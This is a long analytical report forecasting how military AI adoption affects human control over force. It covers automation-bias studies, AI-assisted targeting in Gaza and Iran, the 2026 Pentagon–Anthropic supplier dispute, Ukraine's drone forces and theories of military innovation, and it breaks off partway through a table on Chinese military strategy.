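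Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was correct. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

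| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the description gave no information about accuracy, which the researchers had randomized separately. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, which would mislead them if it were false or described an older version of the software.

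The figures for aversion are probably too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answers, and the totals are about what we would expect if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who gave the right answer and then got the same answer from the AI would apparently count as rejecting the advice. The researchers caution that some people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it.

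It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for other differences. West Point may attract careful people, or the three years between the 2022 public survey and the cadets' survey may have mattered. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part.

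For a forecaster, the study's main limitation is that its conditions helped participants catch the AI's errors. Participants had independent evidence, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a general quoted by Hawley described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." About half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, which would make an attentive person wary. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen a thousand good recommendations will therefore find it much harder to catch a bad one than a cadet who has seen ten of mixed quality.

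### What other studies of military personnel found

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a working military targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

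More detailed information about the recommendation eliminated the gap. According to the abstract, this is a benefit of explainable AI, and the explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But the explanations also removed a source of caution. The effect on control depends on whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and a higher approval rate is not evidence that they can. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

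Senior American officers are similarly cautious. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust various AI-enabled weapons and other military technologies in a hypothetical large war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including accuracy, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level, which one officer's comment put at 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. Oversight by either the United States or international bodies raised trust, as did the highest level of accuracy.

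These officers reacted strongly to harm and to outside rules, so they care about more than their own status. However, they knew the number of civilian deaths before they answered. An officer approving a real strike has only an estimate, which may come from the targeting software itself.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* experiment recorded what participants did in realistic simulations. It suggested that people deciding whether to use lethal force may give an AI tool's data no weight, in which case the tool's warnings would protect nobody. This differs from the aversion in the Israeli study, where people considered the software's advice but were less willing to act on it.

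### Gaza

Israel has used AI systems in Gaza to recommend targets. The best-known are the Gospel and Lavender. Lavender searches large databases for suspected fighters. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, writes that such tools let the Israeli military identify 100 targets a day, up from 50 a year. Outsiders do not know how accurate the systems were.

The most serious claims about human review come from anonymous military sources who spoke to +972 Magazine. According to Responsible Statecraft, they said that Lavender scored everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. War on the Rocks cites whistleblowers' accounts of extremely quick approvals as evidence that review had become a formality. A passage from the Israeli study, quoted in a comment under Schneier's post, repeats reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as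 20 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that targets were approved in seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. That would place the problem higher in the chain of command. If a commander has already set the minimum score, a junior officer can check that a target meets it but has little standing to object that it is too low.

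Without staffing figures and time records, outsiders cannot tell from the number of targets which account in the dispute was closer to the truth. Ten analysts working ten-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of 100 targets, while one person spending 20 seconds on each would finish in about 33 minutes.

Even if officers review each target carefully, they may never have occasion to object to the total destruction, because they review one strike at a time. The law of war does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and they used to leave many alone because they could not find or strike them. Shereshevsky argues that software removes this practical restraint, so destruction can increase greatly even if every attack is lawful.

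### Iran and the school at Minab

The general use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran is well documented. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

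Maven reduces the number of people targeting requires, as well as the time. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the work that disappeared was probably routine, but a smaller staff also means far fewer people who might notice that a target looks wrong.

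On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence, according to Just Security. Accounts of the software's role have changed since then:

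- In March, sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target.
- In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency." Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
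- In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this in a newsletter whose title overstates the finding.

All three accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they are compatible. Officials could have relied on software to propose targets quickly while ignoring its warnings about the age of the data. If CNN's sources are right, people in a hurry did not act on available information that should have stopped the strike, so the problem was not simply that they believed a machine too readily.

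Maven can reduce hours or days of work to minutes, and commanders can use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them. The reported appeal to expediency suggests that at least some people involved in the Minab strike were working too fast for careful review. We would need records of how long reviewers spent on each target to know whether this was typical of the campaign. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) connects the case to the legal duty to verify targets, which applies however fast forces are working.

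### Will armed forces learn from mistakes?

Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the pressures that restrain civilian AI are weak in the military. A company that adopts a faulty system may lose customers or face lawsuits. When a military system fails, taxpayers or civilians on the battlefield usually bear the losses, and secrecy prevents outsiders from finding the fault. Competition with enemies also rewards early adoption. Sullivan adds that the budget reviews in Hegseth's AI strategy in effect penalize units that adopt AI too slowly.

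The Minab investigation supports the argument about secrecy. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that by July investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had not released the results. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking for them on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released the review when Bloomberg described it in September. Officers may have learned from it privately, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

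On the other side, commanders have good reasons to dislike unpredictable weapons, which can kill their own troops, ruin an operation and end careers. The war college officers' distrust of full autonomy fits this view. So does the contrast in Steckler's Carnegie Endowment report between AI's growing use in decision support and the obstacles to autonomous drones.

Patriot shows the weakness in this reply. After 1991, Army leaders believed Patriot was reliable and ignored research that contradicted this, so they did not knowingly accept an unpredictable weapon. Commanders' caution can restrain a bad system only if they find out that it is bad, and Sullivan's argument is strongest on this point. They are most likely to find out when the victims are on their own side. The Air Force acted quickly after Patriot hit friendly aircraft, but Iranian or Palestinian civilians have no armed service to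 step in and withdraw a unit's authority to fire.

### When resistance preserves control

Resistance inside the armed forces is most likely to preserve human control when the officers who resist are responsible for the result, understand the system and can refuse to use it without penalty. Each condition can fail separately. The officer in the F-18 shooting was responsible but misunderstood the automatic mode. An analyst may understand a system's faults but fear being blamed for delay. Responsibility can even make officers more likely to approve a strike if their superiors punish missed targets more than mistaken strikes. Hegseth's requirement to report refused counter-drone requests carries this risk.

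Officers' resistance fails when they are defending only their status, because they may then accept any system that leaves the final approval to them, as one interviewee's remark in the Australian study suggested. It also fails when the pace of work makes refusal impractical, even for conscientious officers. If a headquarters processes targets faster than its staff can check them, the staff will in practice accept most of the software's recommendations.

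One objection is that some attacks leave no time for anyone to refuse. Hawley accepts that defense against a large missile attack requires extensive automation. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue more generally that detailed control suits simple machines, and that commanders of more capable ones should state their intent, set limits and delegate. People can then exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch on an automatic mode and where it may fire. That is reasonable for missile defense, as long as someone can refuse to switch on the automatic mode. It is a weak justification for hurrying attacks on buildings, because a building will usually still be there after someone has reviewed the attack.

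A forecaster can estimate the review time available per target by multiplying the number of reviewers by the minutes each works, then dividing by the number of targets. If 20 people each work one 12-hour shift and must review 500 targets, they have about 29 minutes per target, assuming that one person reviews each target and reviewers do nothing else. If two people must check every target, each person has about 14 minutes per target. The forecaster can then compare these figures with how long a proper check takes, including time to compare old and new images.

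Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean either good recommendations or careless reviewers. An armed force could find out which by secretly planting errors among the recommendations, with a safeguard to prevent any resulting attack. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors in a quiet month and 20 of 50 during an intense exercise, the cause would probably be the faster pace rather than the reviewers themselves. It would also help to know what happened to the careers of officers who refused recommendations.

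In the United States, formal human approval of targets will probably survive, since officers, Congress and current policy all support it. Reviewers' ability to reject targets will probably weaken, especially in headquarters that use target-recommending software during intense campaigns. That ability should last longer where a mistake endangers friendly forces. This forecast would look too pessimistic if the Pentagon kept enough analysts to check targets independently and reviewers caught most errors planted to test them, even at wartime speed, and too optimistic if commanders began to judge reviewers mainly by how many targets they approved.

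## Allowing for private AI suppliers

Theories of military innovation mostly describe how politicians, officers and services influence one another, and give little attention to companies, which in most of the classic cases built what the government ordered. A firm that makes a general-purpose AI model has many other customers and usually knows more about the model than anyone in the armed forces. A defense secretary cannot promote the firm's engineers the way civilian leaders promoted maverick officers in Posen's account, and no service can shape their beliefs at an academy. The firm can also refuse to sell or set conditions on the sale. A forecast therefore has to allow for what suppliers want and how easily the government can replace them.

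### The trade-off between competence and control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that the state wants both competent suppliers and control over them, but cannot maximize both. By control they mean preventing "shirking" (poor effort by suppliers) and "slippage" (developing or using technology in ways the state does not want). Strict supervision takes away the independence that makes firms good at innovation, and highly capable firms are hard to supervise.

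They distinguish four ways in which a state can try to control its suppliers:

- **Collaborative capacity-building:** The state and firms pool their resources, and firms cooperate because they gain from continuing to do so.
- **Soft regulation:** Firms largely govern themselves under voluntary guidelines, and their contracts contain few and flexible conditions.
- **Centralized capacity-building:** The state builds its own expertise so that it can do without the firms.
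- **Hard regulation:** Firms do the work under strict, binding rules, with monitoring and penalties.

Two drivers determine which mode a state chooses. Rapid, disruptive technological change makes the state more dependent on private experts, which favors leaving them independent. Strong geopolitical competition makes the state less tolerant of that independence and more willing to pay for its own capacity.

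| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralized capacity-building |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

When both drivers are strong, the state needs the firms but also needs to control them, so it hires them and imposes binding rules on them. Johansen and Kruck expect no mode to last, because each leaves the state without something it wants, and dissatisfaction leads to another reform. Most rival theories predict that a state will settle on one approach, whether centralizing, deferring to the market or following its institutions' past practice.

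### Four periods in the United States

In the 1990s both drivers were moderate. The United States spent about 13 times as much on defense as China, and AI research was recovering from a slump. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked with universities and companies, but the results were mixed. For example, the Pentagon abandoned LOCAAS, an early attempt at a fully autonomous loitering weapon.

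Technological change sped up in the 2000s, while US leaders still saw China mainly as an economic competitor. The number of AI patents filed worldwide each year almost tripled between 2000 and 2010. The US government encouraged private work, partly through DARPA's prizes for self-driving vehicles, and mostly let companies write their own rules. This soft regulation lasted until the mid-2010s. Future Combat Systems, an Army program for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, showed its drawbacks. The Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner, which made the program hard for Pentagon leaders to oversee. The program was eventually canceled.

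By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China, down from about seven times as much in 2010, and growth in AI patents had stalled. The Pentagon turned to centralized capacity-building, putting more money into its own laboratories and creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to coordinate its AI work. But it could not compete with private companies for talent.

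In the early 2020s both drivers were strong. AI patents rose 62.7 percent from 2021 to 2022, and in 2023 industry produced more than 70 percent of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The government spent much more on AI contractors but also regulated them more strictly. It banned exports of advanced AI chips to China, tightened checks on military drones and stopped agencies from buying Chinese ones.

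Johansen and Kruck reject party politics as an explanation because these shifts do not follow elections. Soft regulation suited the market-friendly administration of George W. Bush, but it continued through Barack Obama's first term. Centralized capacity-building began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, although one might have expected Republicans to favor private industry. Joe Biden, a Democrat, then relied heavily on private companies while regulating them strictly.

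The theory fits this history well, but the test was fairly easy. There are four periods and four combinations of drivers, so each prediction is tested against only one case. The fit is most doubtful in the third period. Patents did level off, but Johansen and Kruck date important deep learning breakthroughs to the 2010s. They also count Directive 3000.09 as part of that period's capacity-building, although it sets rules and was issued in 2012.

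### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Events since their study provide a harder test of the theory. Both drivers are still strong, so it predicts hard regulation with some loss of competence. The best evidence is the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Most of the dates and positions below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

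US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

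Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic was also concerned that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

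Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, after Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, had demanded a role in approving operations and had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

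Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department of War had used two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law at issue** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a 2010 act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
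| **Early ruling** | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: found the measures unlawful | 25 September: upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it. That left only the department's distrust of the company, which Lin found was based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

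In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had worried at the hearing that the model was unpredictable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach." Katsas's concern about unpredictability applies equally to the models that replace Claude, and it is close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

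The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore still stood in late 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public report of a decision. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so even a complete victory would not oblige it to buy Claude.

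### What the dispute says about the theory

A compulsory contract term backed by a severe penalty is a form of hard regulation. The trade-off between competence and control also helps explain why Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to exclude the company, even though a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Compulsion would have kept Anthropic's competence, while exclusion gave up that competence to preserve control.

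The government still wanted Anthropic's expertise. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

Replacing Claude took months rather than years. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, its technology chief confirmed in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. No public figures show how well the replacements perform, so the loss of competence could be trivial or serious. It may also extend beyond one company. CCIA, a technology trade association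 that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

The theory explains the breadth of the punishment less well. Wanting control over military suppliers does not explain why Hegseth would forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to defense. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, leaders' political views can affect how harshly a state treats a supplier, even if they don't determine which of the four modes it adopts.

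A more important limitation for this forecast is that Johansen and Kruck study the state's control over suppliers, not human control over the use of force. The two can move in opposite directions. By insisting on "any lawful use," Hegseth strengthened the department's control over its suppliers and removed one outside limit on autonomous weapons. A forecaster who took "hard regulation" to mean strong safeguards would wrongly predict tighter limits on these weapons.

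### Safeguard, bargaining position or private veto

The argument that Anthropic's refusal is a safeguard rests on the company's knowledge of its models. Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." Its staff do not depend on a military promotion board, so they can object to a use that an ambitious officer might accept. The company also kept the two limits even though it expected to lose business over them. It later estimated that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

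But the protection was weak in practice. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a violation, and it could not shut down a deployed model. The limits also did not cover much of the software that influences attacks. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Claude was reportedly used alongside Maven during the war with Iran. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare therefore had much the same gap as Directive 3000.09. The ban no longer constrained the Pentagon once it had moved to other suppliers.

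There is also evidence that both sides were bargaining. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts after the deadline. Michael's friendly email shows that the government was bargaining too. He accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, and a reputation for caution may well benefit an AI company. Still, a company that cared only about the price would probably have traded away the last two limits as well. Anthropic seems to have treated only those two as fixed, at least until the deadline.

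Hegseth objected that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The democratic argument behind this is serious. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and Johansen and Kruck also warn that relying on private experts gives power to people who are not democratically accountable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the Trump administration, adds that commanders face uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander who had to do that in an emergency would be asking a private company for permission.

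Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits. A supplier that cannot block the use of its product and has several competitors has little veto power. The democratic objection would be stronger if only one company could provide a model the armed forces needed, though that is also when its refusal would protect the most people. Congress could resolve much of this conflict by setting the limits itself. The Senate committee's draft rules on human judgment would apply whichever company supplied the software, and voters could hold someone responsible for them.

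### Adjusting the forecast

As long as several companies offer comparable models, a dispute with one of them should delay adoption by months at most. Dependence on a single supplier could make the delay much longer. The number of companies with models approved for classified work is therefore a useful indicator of how long a dispute could delay adoption.

Contract limits on autonomous weapons will probably become rare in the United States, so human control will depend more on Directive 3000.09 and Congress. This forecast would be wrong if several leading suppliers insisted on similar limits, or if the Pentagon accepted some to get a model it could not find elsewhere. Suppliers could conceivably resist together, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but those companies would give up business that a competitor could take.

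If the trade-off theory is right, dissatisfaction with hard regulation will eventually lead to another reform. The Pentagon might try to build more of its own models, especially if the suppliers willing to accept its terms prove less capable. Government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude's behavior before delivery, but any developer could do that, so changing suppliers would not solve the problem. The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Testing every supplier's models well would address the fear more directly than demanding the suppliers' loyalty.

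## Allowing for war and for other political systems

Scholars have based their theories of military innovation mainly on peacetime armed forces, mostly in Western democracies. A force in combat learns within days whether a weapon works. Units at the front begin many changes themselves because they cannot wait for headquarters, and commanders have less patience with reviews when delays get people killed. In a one-party state, the civilians who intervene are party leaders, and no opposition legislature or independent court can stop them.

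### How Ukraine's drone units became a service

Ukraine's drone units began with soldiers who were already in combat. According to CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, pilots shared tactics across units and dealt directly with manufacturers before they were officially recognized. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst, told Steckler that the most senior leaders at first resisted first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, because they seemed low-tech. Demand from the front eventually overrode these doubts. The leaders' resistance delayed adoption, and nothing in this account suggests that they were asking for better testing.

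Because Ukraine's drone units grew from the bottom up, some were much better equipped than others. Long War Journal's *Ukraine's new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape* reports that many units relied partly on crowdfunding, so those with famous commanders and large social media followings had more equipment. Vadym Sukharevskyi, the first head of the new drone service, said that the success seen in online videos "isn't replicated across the entire front." The service's main task was to spread what had worked to other units.

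President Volodymyr Zelensky began creating the Unmanned Systems Forces by decree on 6 February 2024, and a second decree on 25 June made them part of the armed forces. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) also records that Robert Brovdi, then a major, took command on 3 June 2025. Rosen expected specialists in a new way of fighting to need a generation to reach high command, but this war shortened the wait to a few years.

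Much as in British air defense in the 1930s, people inside the armed forces started the change, and a political leader who feared defeat then gave it an organization. Ukraine's experience also qualifies the earlier evidence that improvisation by soldiers rarely lasts. Improvisation lasted there because the war continued, the methods kept working and the president created a service to preserve them.

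The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Monthly use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to an average of over 200,000 in 2025. These figures are approximate. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, estimate 2025 output at four million robotic and autonomous systems of every kind, which is lower than the Centre's figure for FPV drones alone.

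The drone service says on its website, Unmanned Systems Forces (2026), that its grouping accounts for one in three targets hit. The service has about 2 percent of military personnel, according to 112.ua's *World's First*. These figures are weak evidence that a separate service makes drones more effective, because the grouping absorbed existing drone units in June 2025, and those may already have been among the best. A better sign of innovation is the Defense Ministry's announcement on 15 April 2026 of assault units that combine infantry with air and ground drones, reported in the Kyiv Independent's *'A new model of warfare' — Ukraine's Defense Ministry announces drone assault units* (2026). If the army makes such units common, it will have changed how it plans attacks as well as the weapons it uses.

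### Why jamming favors autonomy in the last stage of flight

An FPV pilot depends on a radio link, which is most likely to fail near the end of the flight. The drone drops low, where the ground can block the signal, and approaches any jammers protecting the target. With terminal guidance such as Ukraine's TFL-1, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone toward it if the link fails.

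According to Steckler, the company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300, and a March 2025 CSIS study found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $700 and 15 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $4,700. Adding the module raises the drone's cost to $1,000, but if 75 percent then arrive, each arrival costs about $1,300. An army that fires hundreds of thousands of drones would need a strong reason not to buy the module. However, a drone that reaches its target may still fail to destroy it, and the study found that precision remained low.

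With terminal guidance, a person still authorizes the attack on a particular target, but nobody can stop it after the link fails. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last few seconds, the pilot can't turn the drone away. This is a smaller loss of control than letting software choose the target, and many older missiles involve the same loss.

Jamming does not always lead to autonomy. Ukraine and Russia also guide drones through long fiber-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect and which leave the pilot in control until impact. A forecaster should ask what other solutions to jamming a force has and what drawbacks those have. Cables limit a drone's range and can snag, so autonomy will probably be more attractive for longer flights.

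Fuller autonomy has spread much less than headlines suggest. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which it would have been unlikely to do if software could replace them. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

### What approval and testing remain in Ukraine

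Ukraine shortened official approval to as little as two weeks but did not abolish it. Much of the remaining scrutiny happens after a system reaches the front, where units abandon what fails and developers change the rest. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers updated Delta, Ukraine's software for combining drone, satellite and sensor data, within days while units were using it. There is little public evidence about what the two-week trials cover or how many systems fail them.

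Central control can also return after a problem appears. Ukrainian soldiers began coordinating attacks through messaging apps because they were convenient, even though the apps exposed information an enemy could exploit. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, more than two years after the full-scale invasion. A wartime force may therefore regulate a tool only after thousands of people depend on it.

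Testing at the front does much less to protect people who don't use the weapon. Horowitz and colleagues mention an explosion in a Romanian port after electronic warfare sent a Ukrainian sea drone off course. A unit can stop buying a drone that misses tanks, but people in a neighboring country have no such influence over Ukrainian suppliers.

War also cannot remove every delay. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently. Urgency shortens delays least when a weapon requires long training and a complicated supply system.

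### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from a 2010 book, explains this difference between drones and fighters more generally. Under the theory, how an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must change its organization to use it. Innovations that need less of both spread faster.

The financial requirement depends mainly on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. The organizational requirement is harder to measure. According to a student journal's *Book Review*, Horowitz judges whether a force can meet it by how broadly the force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. He expected older organizations to be more rigid. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change, while nuclear weapons require money but less change. Expensive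 innovations tend to favor states that are already powerful. Those that require difficult reorganization give the first successful adopter a longer lead, because rivals can't catch up just by buying the same equipment.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). As Rosen's theory would also predict, software that analyzes drone video is easy to adopt, while software that coordinates a battle would require new specialties and new rules of promotion. The contrast with cheap drones is sharp:

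| | Cheap attack drones | AI-run command systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Often under $1,000 each in Ukraine | Cheap to copy, but potentially very expensive to develop and connect to a whole force |
| **Civilian technology** | Plentiful parts | No close equivalent to coordinating a battle |
| **Organizational change** | Small if existing units add drones, large if the army rebuilds units around them | Large, because it changes who makes decisions and which skills lead to command |
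| **Forecast** | Fast spread, with a short lead for the first adopter | Slow spread, with a long lead for a force that succeeds |

The history of cheap drones mostly fits the theory. Russia and Ukraine both built huge fleets during the same war, and the United States copied Iran's Shahed attack drone. SpektreWorks, a small US company, won a $30 million contract for its version, the LUCAS, in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

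But the cost of a drone depends on a country's rules as well as on the technology, so a rich country can be slow to adopt a weapon that is cheap elsewhere. In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones used Chinese components, and about 38 percent still did in 2025. The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones there was "literally 100 times more expensive." According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its Drone Dominance program by mid-2026, but suppliers had shipped fewer than 3,000.

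Critics have found weaknesses in the theory's account of organizations. According to the student review, the theory risks circularity because an analyst may infer from a force's success that it had enough organizational capacity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, other scholars argued that Horowitz should have used size rather than age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups. A forecaster can reduce both problems by first listing the jobs, units and promotion rules that would have to change, and only then looking at which forces have changed them.

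The theory also doesn't predict how much human control will remain. Its logic suggests that a force will find it easiest to add drones and decision aids to existing units while leaving formal command unchanged. Commanders would then keep their right to approve attacks, which matches the cultural forecast.

### When China changes its military strategy

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, which makes it a useful test of civilian intervention. In Posen's theory, frightened civilian leaders overrule officers who stick to old plans. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, found nearly the reverse in China, where major changes came when party leaders agreed with one another and left military planning to senior officers.

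Fravel's argument has two conditions. First, a recent war involving a great power, or a client using that power's weapons, must reveal an important change in how wars are fought. Second, the party's leaders must agree on basic policy and on who holds authority. They can then safely delegate to senior officers, who are also party members and will keep strategy consistent with the party's aims. When leaders are divided, officers become involved in political struggles and have less time for planning.

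China has adopted nine national military strategies since 1949. Fravel counts three as major changes because they required new doctrine, training and organization.

| | Party divided | Party united |
|---|---|---|
| **No important shift in warfare** | No change expected. Mao Zedong imposed a new strategy in 1964 anyway | Minor changes in 1960, 1988, 2004 and 2014 |
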